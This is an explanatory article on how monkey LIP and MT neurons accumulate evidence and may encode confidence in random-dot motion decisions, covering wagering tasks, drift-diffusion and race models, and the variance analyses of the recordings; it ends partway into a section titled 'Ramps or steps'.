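# How the brain accumulates evidence and encodes confidence in perceptual decisions

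## The motion task, the neurons and the wager

A perceptual decision is a judgement about the world based on evidence from the senses, such as whether a shape in the fog is a person. The evidence is usually noisy, and the person judging has some sense of how likely they are to be right. Since the late 1980s neuroscientists have studied these decisions, largely in rhesus monkeys, by recording from neurons while the animal judges a deliberately unclear stimulus. They have found neurons whose firing changes with the evidence. Some of that firing also predicts how much the animal will bet on its answer.

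Philosophers and statisticians write a degree of belief as a number from 0 to 1, called a credence, and many of them have linked that number to the odds at which a person would bet. A monkey staking juice on a judgement looks much like that person, but it is harder to settle whether its neurons represent probabilities in the philosophers' sense. The answer depends heavily on what the animal sees, which neurons the electrode records and how much juice each bet can win.

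### The random-dot motion task

Much of this research uses one stimulus, a circular patch of flickering dots. A monkey watches the patch while keeping its gaze on a small mark in the middle of the screen. Some of the dots move together, to the left or right, while the rest jump about at random. The monkey reports the direction with a saccade, a fast eye movement, to one of two targets. If it is right, it gets a drop of juice.

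Experimenters set the difficulty by changing the coherence, or motion strength, which is the percentage of dots that move in the same direction. Each dot appears for a few milliseconds, vanishes, and reappears a few hundredths of a second later. The coherence is the probability that it reappears shifted in the chosen direction rather than at a random location. At 100% the whole patch drifts one way, and at 0% it looks like snow on an old television. At low coherence a single dot rarely takes two steps in a row in the chosen direction, so the monkey cannot solve the task by following one dot and has to pool motion information across the patch and over time.

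Monkeys and people do this task about equally well, according to the textbook chapter *Decision-Making and Consciousness*. Both are nearly perfect when the motion is strong and drop towards 50% correct as it weakens. At 0% motion strength there is no right answer, so the experimenter rewards a random half of the trials. The monkey still goes left on some of these trials and right on others, because chance fluctuations in the dots and in its own neurons tip the evidence one way. These trials are useful because the experimenter's motion setting is the same before both choices, so it cannot explain any difference in how a neuron fires before them.

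The motion task grew out of a problem with an earlier one, in which Vernon Mountcastle trained monkeys to compare two vibrations on a fingertip, a few seconds apart. The monkeys had to remember the first vibration, but Mountcastle never found neurons that maintained a signal of its frequency during the gap. William Newsome replaced the vibrations with moving dots, a stimulus Anthony Movshon had developed, so that the monkey judges a single stimulus and has nothing to remember. The two possible directions also stay the same at every level of difficulty, so the same neurons are relevant to easy and hard trials.

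In some versions the experimenter decides how long the dots stay on. In the reaction-time version the monkey answers whenever it is ready, so the experimenter can also measure how long the decision took.

### From MT to LIP

Motion signals reach area MT, a region of visual cortex where almost every neuron fires more for one direction of motion than for others. MT in each hemisphere contains a complete map of the opposite half of the visual field, and neighbouring neurons tend to fire most for the same direction. Each neuron has a receptive field, the part of the visual field where a stimulus changes its firing. Newsome's group sized the patch of dots to fit the receptive field of the neuron under study, so that neuron was about as well suited as any to supply evidence for the decision.

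An MT neuron that prefers rightward motion fires faster as rightward motion gets stronger and slower as leftward motion gets stronger. At 0% coherence it still fires above its resting rate, since random dots include some rightward steps. Neurons that prefer leftward motion do the reverse. Subtracting the average rate of the left-preferring neurons from that of the right-preferring ones gives a difference whose sign indicates the direction, positive for right and negative for left. This difference is the simplest example of a decision variable, the running quantity that a decision process compares with a criterion or bound. Because the difference is noisy, the left-preferring neurons will sometimes fire more when rightward motion is weak, and a monkey that relies on the difference will then get the trial wrong.

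A decision made in a tenth of a second could rely on a brief sample of MT activity, but decisions about weak motion often take more than half a second and become more accurate with longer viewing. The brain must therefore add up the evidence and hold on to the total. This led researchers to study the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of parietal cortex that receives motion signals from MT. LIP neurons fire before planned eye movements and can keep firing for several seconds after a target has disappeared. Each neuron fires when a stimulus appears in a particular region of space or when the animal plans to look there. Physiologists call this region the neuron's "response field" rather than its "receptive field" because LIP neurons are neither purely sensory nor purely motor.

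In the classic experiments, one choice target sits inside the neuron's response field and the other outside it. The neuron's firing should increase as the monkey comes to favor the target inside. But the neuron is active because the monkey is preparing to move its eyes, so it is hard to distinguish weighing the evidence from preparing to act.

Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch describe such a recording in *Neural basis of concurrent deliberation toward a choice and degree of confidence*. Surgeons attach a titanium post to the monkey's skull, along with a small chamber over an opening in the bone above parietal cortex. During a session, an infrared camera tracks the monkey's eyes. The experimenters lower a thin probe with 32 or 128 contacts until it reaches LIP, typically 8 to 12 millimetres down, and wait 30 to 60 minutes for it to settle. Software later sorts the electrical pulses, or spikes, by neuron.

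To find each neuron's response field, the experimenters flash a target for a tenth of a second at one of 30 or 36 locations. The monkey holds its gaze still for 0.8 seconds and then looks at the remembered location. The experimenters plot each neuron's firing during that wait against the target's location, then position the choice targets to match the response fields. In 29 sessions with two monkeys, they recorded 407 neurons, counting some small clusters that the software could not separate.

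Neurons spike irregularly, so one neuron on one trial reveals very little. Researchers usually align many trials to the same event, such as the start of the motion, and average them. This preserves what repeats from trial to trial but removes the differences, which might explain why the same weak motion leads to a left choice on one trial and a right choice on another. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues avoided averaging across trials by using newer probes that record as many as 203 LIP neurons at once, enough to follow a single decision. The drawback is that experimenters can't position the targets to suit each neuron's response field when recording so many, and on average only about one neuron in seven had the target on the opposite side of space in its field.

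### What "confidence" means

Fetsch, Kiani and Shadlen (2014), in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Decision*, define confidence as the degree of belief, before any feedback, that a decision is correct. Most researchers in the field would accept this definition. Confidence is a graded estimate about a particular choice, and it differs from certainty about the stimulus. An observer can be unsure how fast the dots are moving, or how many of them move together, and still be highly confident that "left" was the right answer.

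Researchers disagree about what the graded estimate represents. On one view, it is the probability that the choice is correct, given the evidence. Xue (2024) attributes the popularity of this view partly to its intuitiveness, since experimenters usually ask people to report that probability. But the view assumes that subjects know the structure of the task and compute the probability correctly.

The rival view, which requires less of the subject, comes from Boundy-Singer, Ziemba and Goris (2022). They model confidence as a noisy estimate of decision reliability, which is the distance of the decision variable from the criterion, divided by the estimated noise in that variable. The subject's estimate of this noise may also be uncertain, and that uncertainty is called meta-uncertainty.

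The same decision reliability can correspond to different probabilities of being correct, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the right-minus-left difference in firing on some trial is +10 spikes per second, the criterion is zero, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. Decision reliability is then 10 divided by 5, or 2. Suppose also that left and right are equally common and the noise is bell-shaped. If all the motion in the session is strong, so that the difference averages +5 on rightward trials and −5 on leftward ones, the probability that "right" is correct is about 98%. If all the motion is weak and the averages are +1 and −1, the same difference of +10 gives a probability of only about 69%. To convert decision reliability into a probability, the subject has to know what kinds of trials the session contains.

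### Getting an animal to report it

People can rate their confidence on a scale. These ratings are easy to collect and allow fine gradations, though one person's "80" may be another's "60". Monkeys can't be instructed to rate their confidence, but they can learn to press one button when sure and another when unsure if doing so earns them more reward. Every measure of confidence in animals therefore also reflects what the animal wants.

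The sure-bet, or opt-out, task lets the animal decline the judgement and take a smaller, certain reward. Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, presented the sure target on a random half of trials, at least half a second after the motion had ended. The monkey could not know in advance whether the sure target would appear, so it had reason to judge the motion every time. The drawback is that when the monkey takes the sure reward, it does not reveal which direction it would have chosen.

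Another measure of confidence is waiting time, which researchers first used in rats. The animal makes a choice, and if it is correct, a reward arrives after an unpredictable delay. The animal can give up at any point and start a new trial. Waiting after an error earns nothing, so a longer wait suggests more confidence (or more patience, which also varies). Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch point out that a gap between the choice and the report may also encourage the animal to keep evaluating after it has chosen, which makes it harder to tell when confidence forms.

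The monkey reports the direction of motion and wagers on its answer with a single eye movement. It sees four targets, two on the left and two on the right. The upper target in each pair is a high bet and the lower one is a low bet. A correct high bet earns more juice than a correct low bet. A wrong high bet adds a wait of two to three seconds on the next trial, while a wrong low bet has no penalty. Each trial yields a choice, a reaction time and a wager. The monkeys' accuracy stayed high on low-bet trials, so they were not just using the low bet to avoid deciding.

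### When a bet is worth taking

The betting definition of credence, which Jackson sets out in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, equates a person's credence in a claim with the price at which they would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 unit if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Someone willing to pay $0.80 for a bet that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Strictly, the units are "utils", which measure what something is worth to the bettor, and dollars stand in for them. Bruno de Finetti held that credences are dispositions to bet, while Frank Ramsey treated betting as a way to measure them. Many epistemologists now doubt that credence and betting are so closely tied, partly because someone could have credences without any interest in betting.

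The opt-out task is very nearly this purchase. Let a correct choice be worth 1 to the monkey, an error worth 0 and the sure reward worth *r*, a fraction between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability that the choice is right, betting on it brings in *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* on average, and the safe option brings in *r*. A monkey out for the most reward should therefore bet on its choice when

*p* > *r*.

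An animal that turns down the sure reward in effect gives up *r* for a bet that yields 1 if its choice is right, so on the betting definition it has a credence of at least *r* in that choice. With two directions, a subject that follows its evidence is always at least 50% likely to be right, so the sure reward should never tempt it if *r* is 0.5 or less.

For the simultaneous wager, call the high reward *H*, the low reward *L* and the cost of a wrong high bet *c*. The average returns are

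high bet: *pH* − (1 − *p*)*c*

low bet: *pL*.

The high bet is better when *pH* − *c* + *pc* > *pL*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*c* + *H* − *L*) > *c*, and so the monkey should bet high when

*p* > *c*/(*c* + *H* − *L*).

If the penalty equals the extra reward, *c* = *H* − *L*, the threshold is 0.5 and the monkey should always bet high. Low bets make sense only when the penalty is larger than the extra reward.

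Neither rule requires the monkey to represent a probability. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's two monkeys together completed more than 200,000 trials, and over that many trials an animal could learn which level of decision reliability, or of anything else that tracks accuracy, makes a high bet worthwhile.

Both thresholds also depend on how much the animal values the rewards, which the experimenter cannot set. Suppose the sure reward contains 60% as much juice as the full one. If value is proportional to volume, the monkey breaks even when its probability of being correct is 0.6. But a monkey that has already drunk a fair amount may find the smaller drop three quarters as good as the larger one, which raises the break-even point to 0.75. It will then opt out more often at the same level of confidence.

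The threshold for betting high also depends on how the monkey weighs juice against time. In Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch's experiment, the high reward was only about a tenth larger than the low one. If the extra wait bothers the monkey as much as losing a quarter of a low reward, the threshold is about 0.70. If it bothers the monkey as much as losing half of one, the threshold is about 0.83. Nobody knows how much the wait actually bothers the monkey, and the experimenters did not try to derive a threshold from the payoffs. They chose rewards and penalties that produced a good spread of high and low bets. The monkeys still bet high too often for their purposes, so the experimenters usually placed the high-bet targets two to five degrees of visual angle further out, where they were less attractive to look at.

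## Theory: how accumulated evidence could become a probability of being right

To bet well, an animal needs an internal quantity that rises and falls with its chance of being right. One candidate is the log odds, the logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. A 50% chance of being right gives log odds of 0, 73% gives 1, 88% gives 2 and 98% gives 4. Peirce and Jastrow suggested in 1884 that confidence is proportional to the log odds of a correct answer. Fetsch and colleagues consider this the first attempt to describe confidence with an equation. It leaves open how a brain could compute the log odds from noisy firing rates alone.

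### One sample and a criterion

The simplest solution comes from signal detection theory, developed in the 1950s. The observer gets one noisy sample, compares it with a criterion and chooses accordingly. In the motion task, the sample could be the right-minus-left difference in MT firing, with the criterion at zero. An error occurs when noise pushes the sample to the wrong side of the criterion. Earlier psychologists had explained errors as guesses, which people made when a signal was too weak to cross a sensory threshold. As Shadlen and Kiani (2013) explain in *Decision Making as a Window on Cognition*, signal detection theory doesn't need guesses, because every sample falls on one side of the criterion or the other.

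Confidence is then the distance between the sample and the criterion. If motion strength is fixed, this distance is proportional to the log odds, so the observer can use the same sample to make the choice and to get a usable measure of confidence in it.

The theory also predicts, oddly, that stronger motion should make people more confident in their correct choices but less confident in their errors, because confidence rises with a sample's distance from the criterion. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and weak rightward motion moves the average sample to 0.5. Samples on the correct side then lie an average of 1.0 from the criterion, and those on the wrong side lie 0.64 from it. If strong motion moves the average sample to 2, the average distance rises to about 2.1 on the correct side but falls to 0.37 on the wrong side, where most samples land only just past the criterion.

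### Adding time and bounds

A model with only one sample of evidence does not explain why some decisions take longer than others. In the drift-diffusion model, which Ratcliff introduced in 1978, evidence arrives continuously. The observer adds it to a running total, *v*, which rises with evidence for "right" and falls with evidence for "left". The average rate at which the total changes is the drift, *m*. Stronger motion produces a larger drift, and noise makes the total wander around its average path. The observer chooses right when *v* reaches an upper bound and left when it reaches a lower bound.

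If the variance of the noise grows by 1 every second and the bounds are at +1 and −1, a drift of 0.5 per second produces 73% correct choices, which take 0.92 seconds on average. A drift of 2 per second produces 98% correct choices, which take 0.48 seconds on average. Moving the bounds outwards makes the observer slower and more accurate. Because the drift and the bounds determine both speed and accuracy, Shadlen and Kiani could set the model's parameters from reaction times and then predict how often the subject would be right at each motion strength.

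The statistics behind the model go back to Abraham Wald in the 1940s. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of one direction against the other are the log odds before any evidence, plus one term for each sample (*Evidence accumulation in a Laplace domain decision space*, 2018). Each term is the log of the sample's probability under the first direction minus the log of its probability under the second. In Wald's test, the observer keeps sampling until the sum reaches a set level. If the observer knows how strong the motion will be, this gives the best trade-off between speed and accuracy. The drift-diffusion model amounts to the same test in continuous time.

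Confidence is harder to explain, as Calder-Travis, Charles and colleagues (2024) show in *Bayesian Confidence in Optimal Decisions*. The observer chooses "right" when the total reaches the upper bound, so every "right" choice is made at the same total. If confidence reflects the total, the observer should be equally confident in all of these choices. But people's confidence varies, and within a given task they tend to be less confident in their slower choices.

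### From a total to log odds

It helps to work out what an ideal observer should believe. Ignore the bounds for now and suppose that the experimenter stops the motion after *t* seconds. Rightward motion has drift +*m*, leftward motion has drift −*m*, and the two are equally common. After *t* seconds the total has a bell-shaped distribution with variance *t*, centred on *mt* for rightward motion and on −*mt* for leftward motion. The height of the rightward curve at *v* is proportional to exp[−(*v* − *mt*)²/2*t*], and that of the leftward curve to exp[−(*v* + *mt*)²/2*t*]. The log odds of "right" are the logarithm of the ratio of these heights:

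log odds = [(*v* + *mt*)² − (*v* − *mt*)²] / 2*t* = 4*mvt* / 2*t* = 2*mv*.

Each small piece of evidence adds 2*m* times its own size to the log odds, so the log odds depend on the total evidence and not on how long it took to accumulate. With *m* = 0.5 and *v* = 1, a total of 1 gives log odds of 1 and a 0.73 probability of being right, whether it took half a second or five seconds to reach. *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model* (2018) gives the same result for a choice made at a bound, where the odds depend on the height of the bound and the amount of noise but not on time. An observer who knows the difficulty should therefore be equally confident in every choice.

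But in most experiments easy and hard trials come in random order, and the subject doesn't know which kind it is watching. The observer then has to average the height of each curve over all the drifts that might have produced the total. If we leave out factors common to both directions, a drift *m* contributes exp(*mv* − *m*²*t*/2) to the average for "right" and exp(−*mv* − *m*²*t*/2) to the average for "left". The *m*²*t* terms no longer cancel, because they differ from one drift to another.

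Suppose that drifts of 0.5 and 2 are equally likely, and that the total is 1. After half a second, the weak drift contributes 1.55 to "right" and the strong one 2.72, or 4.27 together. They contribute 0.57 and 0.05 to "left", or 0.62 together. The probability that "right" is correct is therefore 4.27/(4.27 + 0.62), about 0.87. If the total is still 1 after two seconds, the contributions to "right" are 1.28 and 0.14, and those to "left" are 0.47 and almost 0, so the probability falls to about 0.75.

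A subject offered a sure reward worth 80% of the full reward should therefore bet on its choice at half a second but take the sure reward at two seconds, even though the accumulated evidence is the same at both times.

The observer's estimate of the difficulty has changed. Strong motion (a drift of 2) would have brought the total to about 4 after two seconds, so a total of only 1 makes it very likely that the motion was weak (a drift of 0.5). With the total at 1, the probability that the motion was strong is 57% at half a second and 7% at two seconds. That total implies a 98% chance of being right if the motion is strong, but only a 73% chance if it is weak.

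If difficulty varies smoothly there is a neat formula. Calder-Travis, Bogacz and Yeung (2023), in *Expressions for Bayesian confidence of drift diffusion observers in fluctuating stimuli tasks*, let the drift vary from trial to trial around its average *m* with variance *σ*². In the units used here, their result becomes

log odds = 2*mv* / (1 + *σ*²*t*).

When *σ* is zero, this expression reduces to 2*mv*. When *σ*² is 1, the same total gives a value half as large after one second as it would if the drift were known, and a third as large after two seconds.

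Time lowers confidence only when one compares equal totals, as happens when bounds end each decision at the same total. Watching for longer does not otherwise make people less sure, because the total usually ends up further from zero. In the two-drift example, an observer who has to watch for half a second will be right 78% of the time, and one who has to watch for two seconds will be right 88% of the time.

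Putting the bounds back does not change how the total and time convert to log odds. Once both are known, the total's path gives no further information about the drift, so the fact that it had not touched a bound earlier favours neither direction. Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and Pouget (2014), in *Relation between Belief and Performance in Perceptual Decision Making*, show that this holds for bounds of any shape. They also warn that sorting trials by motion strength makes an ideal observer who doesn't know the coherence look overconfident on hard trials and underconfident on easy ones, even though its confidence matches its accuracy over the whole session. At 0% coherence, for example, this observer is right half the time, but random fluctuations still push the total towards one side, so its confidence is above 50%.

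A brain could make this conversion without the algebra, by learning from feedback how often a given total of evidence at a given time led to a reward. It could also infer the probability from knowledge of how the task works. Both methods would produce the same bets in a familiar task. The bets should differ when the mix of difficulties changes, because an animal that has only learned the old associations would need new feedback to correct them.

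### Two accumulators

In the 1970s, Douglas Vickers proposed another source of confidence, the balance of evidence. In a race model, each option has its own accumulator, and the first to reach its bound determines the choice and the decision time. The winner is always at its bound when the race ends, but the loser could be anywhere below its own. In his account, confidence depends on the winner's total minus the loser's. A narrow win implies that the evidence for the choice was weak.

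His proposal is closer to the log odds than it might seem. Suppose that motion towards one option drives its accumulator up at rate *m* and the other down at the same rate, and that the noise in each has variance 1 per second, with correlation *ρ* between the two. If the subject knows the motion strength and nothing stops the totals from falling, the same algebra as before gives

log odds = 2*m*(winner − loser) / (1 − *ρ*).

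With independent noise (*ρ* = 0), a drift of 0.5 and a bound at 2, the log odds of being right are 0.5 (a 62% chance) when the losing accumulator is at 1.5, and 3 (a 95% chance) when it is at −1.

When the correlation between the two accumulators is *ρ* = −1, the loser is a mirror image of the winner, so its final level is as fixed as the winner's and the race is equivalent to the drift-diffusion model. The motion task should produce some negative correlation, because a rightward flicker in the dots counts for one accumulator and against the other. But noise also arises separately in the two groups of neurons, which keeps them from being perfect mirror images. How much information the loser adds depends on the amount of this separate noise.

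When difficulty is unknown, decision time also affects confidence in a race model. *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* therefore bases confidence on both the balance of evidence and the decision time. In this model, subjects report high confidence when the log odds of being correct pass a fixed criterion.

An experimenter who knows the choice and its timing can work out what an ideal drift-diffusion observer believes, because all choices made at the same moment rest on the same total. In a race model, the belief varies even among such choices, because it also depends on the losing accumulator's total, which the experimenter cannot observe from behaviour. When Drugowitsch and colleagues simulated both models, the correlation between the observer's belief on single trials and the percentage correct at that decision time was nearly 1 in the drift-diffusion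 model but about 0.18 in the race model. Behaviour alone may therefore be a poor guide to confidence on a particular trial, which is a good reason to record from the neurons.

### Choice first, or both at once

Confidence could also come from evidence that arrives too late to affect the choice. Signals take time to travel through the brain, so in the motion task roughly the last 0.3 seconds of the stimulus before the response does not affect the decision. In a serial model, the observer makes the choice first and then keeps accumulating evidence to judge it. The total can move in either direction after it reaches the bound, which gives different levels of confidence even with a single accumulator. In a parallel model, the same evidence is used for the choice and the confidence at the same time.

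Continued accumulation is a reasonable explanation of confidence when people report a choice and then rate how sure they are. Late evidence tends to support correct choices and undermine wrong ones, and people sometimes change their minds before giving the rating. But Calder-Travis and colleagues report that an influential model of this kind predicts a weaker link between confidence and response time than people show. Continued accumulation is also harder to apply when subjects report choice and confidence at once, since no time remains for the second stage unless they choose early and wait to respond. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch found that a parallel model fitted their monkeys' simultaneous choices and wagers well, but a serial model did not.

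Late evidence also complicates the interpretation of errors. Fetsch and colleagues simulated a single accumulator that kept running for a quarter of a second after reaching the bound. In the simulation, confidence in errors fell as the motion got stronger, as signal detection theory predicts. Some researchers had treated this pattern as a signature of confidence and used it to identify neurons that encode confidence. The simulation suggests that the pattern may only reflect a delay between the choice and confidence reports.

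A single accumulator is still plausible. An observer could lower its bounds as time passes, so that late choices rest on less evidence, or it could discount the total for elapsed time, as in the formula above. Calder-Travis and colleagues compared many such variants with data from a new preregistered experiment. The best models used both evidence arriving after the choice and a penalty for time, and some fitted the confidence reports very well. The researchers see no need to give up the single accumulator. But the size of the penalty was not quite right for the task, so subjects seem to have followed the general shape of the ideal rule but not its exact values.

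### Separating evidence from time

Slow decisions are usually hard, so a link between slowness and low confidence could just mean that people notice when the evidence is weak. Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014) tried to separate the effects of evidence strength and decision time on confidence in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*. Six people watched moving dots and looked at one of two horizontal bars, one above the centre of the screen for upward motion and one below for downward. Each bar was shaded from red on the left to green on the right. Looking at the red end meant "guessing" and looking at the green end meant "certain", so a single eye movement gave both the choice and the confidence. A sound then indicated whether the choice was correct.

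All six participants were more confident when the motion was stronger and, at any given strength, less confident when they took longer to decide. The motion in random dots varies between trials even at a fixed coherence, so the slow trials might have had less motion in them. But confidence was still lower on slower trials when Kiani and colleagues repeated identical sequences of dots, and when they accounted for the motion actually present on each trial.

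Five of the six people were more confident in their errors when the motion was stronger, the opposite of what signal detection theory predicts. Elapsed time would explain this, because stronger motion makes errors faster as well as rarer. A race model that included both a losing accumulator and an effect of elapsed time reproduced the pattern. The fit to confidence is more impressive because Kiani and colleagues set the model's parameters using only the reaction times.

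They then tried to lengthen decisions without making them less accurate. On half of the trials with 0% or 3.2% coherence, they took the 160 milliseconds of motion that the subject had just seen and played it backwards. This should roughly cancel the evidence from those frames and return the total to where it had been, while taking up about a third of a second. None of the five subjects noticed, and their reaction times rose by 223 milliseconds on average. Accuracy did not change detectably over 1,395 trials, which were enough to reveal a drop of about 4.5 percentage points, but confidence fell in four of the five subjects.

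An ideal observer who doesn't know the difficulty should behave this way. With bounds at ±1 and a drift of 0.5, a choice has a 73% chance of being right however long it takes, but an observer who thinks the drift might have been 2 should still grow less confident as time passes. The subjects could not know that the experimenters had made some of their decision time uninformative.

Playing the dots backwards cancels the evidence on the screen but not the noise in the brain, which continues to build up, and accuracy did fall slightly. Kiani and colleagues calculated how much this should lower confidence, and in four of the five people confidence fell by more than that. A reversed pulse is also a burst of contrary evidence, so people may lose confidence because the evidence conflicts, whether or not they keep track of time. The experiment cannot fully rule this out.

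The analysis also cannot show that the subjects had a probability in mind. It assumes only that they looked further towards the green end when they were more confident, so any quantity that ranks the trials in the same order would fit equally well.

### Dividing by the noise

Decision reliability, the distance from the criterion divided by the estimated noise, is one such quantity. In Boundy-Singer and colleagues' model, the subject's estimate of the noise is correct on average but varies from trial to trial. The standard deviation of this estimate is called meta-uncertainty. The subject reports high confidence when decision reliability exceeds a fixed level.

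In the earlier example, the sample is 10 spikes per second from the criterion and the true noise is 5. If the subject reports high confidence when the ratio of distance to noise is above 1.75, an accurate estimate of the noise gives a ratio of 2 and a confident report. If the subject estimates the noise as 8 on another trial, the ratio is 1.25 and the report is "not confident", even though the evidence and the choice are the same. High meta-uncertainty makes people report high confidence too often on hard trials and too rarely on easy ones. In the extreme case, their confident choices are no more reliable than the others. Accuracy doesn't suffer, because the choice doesn't depend on the noise estimate. The model can therefore distinguish people who see the stimulus poorly from people who judge their own decisions poorly, and it has done well in tests on human ratings.

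The definition does not include time, but it can be applied to an accumulated total. After *t* seconds the noise in *v* has a standard deviation of √*t*, so the reliability is *v*/√*t*. A total of 1 has a reliability of 1.41 at half a second and 0.71 at two seconds. Confidence therefore declines with time on this account too, and data from a session that mixes easy and hard trials may not be enough to tell this account from one in which the brain calculates a probability.

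A session with only one known difficulty should be more revealing, because the log odds for a given total stay at 2*mv* however long the decision takes, while *v*/√*t* keeps falling. The contrast may be less clear in practice. Attention and other internal conditions vary, so the same stimulus can produce a different drift from one trial to the next, which would give an ideal observer some reason to use time even when the stimulus never changes.

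### Predictions for recordings

If LIP neurons carry the running total, their firing should climb faster when the motion is stronger. In a reaction-time task with fixed bounds, neurons with the chosen target in their response fields should reach about the same rate just before every choice, easy or hard, fast or slow, so their final rate would not predict the monkey's wager. In a race model, the monkey should bet high more often when the neurons that favour the losing target are firing less at the moment of choice, even among trials with the same motion strength, choice and reaction time. This relationship would not appear if the losing accumulator were a perfect mirror image of the winning one.

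Timing can distinguish serial models from parallel ones. If the monkey settles its choice first, activity that predicts the wager should emerge only after activity that predicts the choice has ended. If both develop together, activity should predict the wager while the monkey is still watching the dots.

None of these results would show that a neuron encodes a probability, since a total that rises and falls with the evidence would also predict bets. A stricter test compares different totals that imply the same chance of being correct. If drifts of 0.5 and 2 are equally likely, a total of about 0.6 after half a second and a total of 1 after two seconds both give a rightward choice about a 75% chance of being correct. A neuron should fire at the same rate in both cases if it encodes this probability, but at different rates if it encodes accumulated evidence. If it encodes accumulated evidence,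 then before the monkey bets, some later stage would have to account for the elapsed time.

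## Recordings during choices: do neurons accumulate evidence?

*Motion perception* (Shadlen and Newsome, 1996) reports the first recordings from LIP during the motion task, in a version without bets. Two monkeys watched the dots for two seconds, waited up to another second, and then looked at a target. One target was in the neuron's response field, and the experimenters kept the dots outside it as far as they could, so a change in firing was more likely to reflect the choice or the coming eye movement than the sight of moving dots.

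The firing predicted the choice, often within half a second of the dots appearing. With the neurons that showed this most clearly, an experimenter could usually tell where the monkey would look by listening to the spikes over a loudspeaker.

Shadlen and Newsome had picked neurons that fire before planned eye movements, so it wasn't surprising that their firing predicted the monkey's choice. But a neuron that only prepares a movement should fire in the same way before every movement to the same target. Across 47 neurons, firing predicted the choice sooner and more reliably when the motion was stronger. At 6.4% coherence, the monkeys made 1,239 correct choices and 587 errors. Before an error, firing still predicted where the monkey would look, but less clearly than before a correct choice, presumably because the dots were moving the other way.

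Shadlen and Newsome (2001), in *Neural Basis of a Perceptual Decision in the Parietal Cortex (Area LIP)*, reported on 104 neurons. On average, firing began to rise or fall about 175 milliseconds after the dots appeared. Motion strength had a small effect on firing compared with the choice. In the second half-second of viewing, going from no coherent motion to the strongest motion raised the rate by 2.7 spikes per second before choices into the response field, and lowered it by 4.2 before choices away from it. Because eye movements also differ slightly between easy and hard trials, Shadlen and Newsome repeated the analysis on 45 neurons, allowing for the speed, size, timing and accuracy of each saccade, and the effect of motion strength remained. By the time the eyes moved, however, the firing reflected only which target the monkey had chosen.

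### Ramps that end at the same level

A monkey that has to watch the dots for two seconds may decide after 0.3 seconds, and the experimenter can't tell when it decided. Shadlen's laboratory therefore recorded 54 more LIP neurons in two monkeys that could answer as soon as they were ready.

When the monkey chose the target in the response field, the average firing rate climbed steadily while the monkey watched the motion. It rose by about 22 spikes per second per second at 0% coherence and by about 89 at 51.2% coherence. About 50 milliseconds before the saccade, the rate had reached roughly 69 spikes per second at every motion strength, as expected if the decision ends when the accumulated evidence reaches a bound.

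The ramps also predicted reaction times among trials with the same motion strength. At 6.4% coherence, the firing rate rose by 53 spikes per second each second on the faster half of trials and by 34 on the slower half, but the rates just before the saccade did not differ. While recording from three of the neurons, the experimenters repeated identical sequences of dots, and the monkey still answered sooner when the firing was higher. So at least some of the variation in decision time comes from inside the brain.

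When the monkey chose the other target, the same neurons' firing fell, and it fell further for stronger motion. Just before the saccade, it still depended on motion strength instead of reaching a common level. A race model predicts this difference between the winning and losing accumulators.

Firing in LIP also has a component, called urgency, that rises over time independently of the evidence. At 0% coherence the dots favour neither target, yet the average firing rate over all trials still rises. Urgency pushes every accumulator towards its bound, so a monkey eventually answers even when the evidence is perfectly balanced. This has the same effect on behaviour as lowering the bounds over time.

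Urgency may also explain how monkeys trade accuracy for speed. *A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP*, with 70 neurons from two monkeys, found that firing started higher when the monkeys were working for speed than when they were working for accuracy, but ended at a similar level. Firing therefore had less far to rise when they were working for speed. Modellers usually represent haste differently, by lowering the bound. When monkeys choose among four targets instead of two, firing starts lower and ends at the usual level.

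### Does the noise add up too?

A ramp in the average firing shows that the drift accumulates. In the drift-diffusion model the noise accumulates too, but averaging over trials removes it, so the ramp can't show whether noise accumulates in the neurons.

Churchland, Kiani and colleagues (2011), in *Variance as a Signature of Neural Computations during Decision Making*, looked for accumulated noise in the variance of 70 LIP neurons. The number of spikes in a short window varies between trials for two reasons. The underlying firing rate may differ, and spikes come irregularly even when the rate is the same. A standard result in probability separates the two:

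variance of the count = variance of the expected count + average variance at a given rate.

Accumulated noise makes a neuron's expected spike count vary from trial to trial, and irregular spiking adds further variance to the measured count. Churchland and colleagues assumed that this added variance is proportional to the average count, and subtracted it from the measured variance. Suppose a neuron averages 3 spikes in a 60-millisecond window and irregular spiking contributes a variance of 3. If the measured variance is 3.5, the remaining 0.5 comes from differences in the firing rate across trials, and the rate has a standard deviation of about 12 spikes per second. The exact proportion for a real neuron is unknown, so the researchers used the largest value that never made the remainder negative.

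If the rate is a sum of independent random steps, each with the same variance, the variance after *n* steps is *n* times the variance of one step. It should grow in a straight line. The model also predicts how strongly the totals at two moments in a trial should correlate. The total after *j* steps is the total after *i* steps plus some new ones, so the two share only the variance of the first *i* steps, and

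correlation = *i* / √(*i* × *j*) = √(*i*/*j*).

The first and second totals therefore have a correlation of 0.71, the first and fourth 0.5, and the fourth and fifth 0.89. Correlations should weaken as the gap between two moments grows, and for a given gap they should be stronger later in the trial.

Churchland and colleagues found both patterns. From about 170 milliseconds after the motion began, the variance of the rate rose linearly, at about the same speed with two targets as with four. In the last 150 milliseconds before a saccade into the response field, the variance dropped sharply, as expected if these trials all end at the same bound, but it stayed high before saccades to the opposite target.

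Several other processes produce the same average ramp but fail these tests. If each trial had a smooth ramp with its own random slope, the variance would grow with the square of time, and any two moments would be almost perfectly correlated, since a trial that started above average would stay there. If the brain amplified fresh noise more and more during the trial, the variance would also grow with the square of time, but separate moments would hardly be correlated. The tests are less good at distinguishing between kinds of accumulator. Churchland and colleagues also simulated an attractor network, in which groups of neurons excite themselves and inhibit each other until the activity settles into one of a few stable states. Its variance grew much as in diffusion for several hundred milliseconds.

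### Ramps or steps

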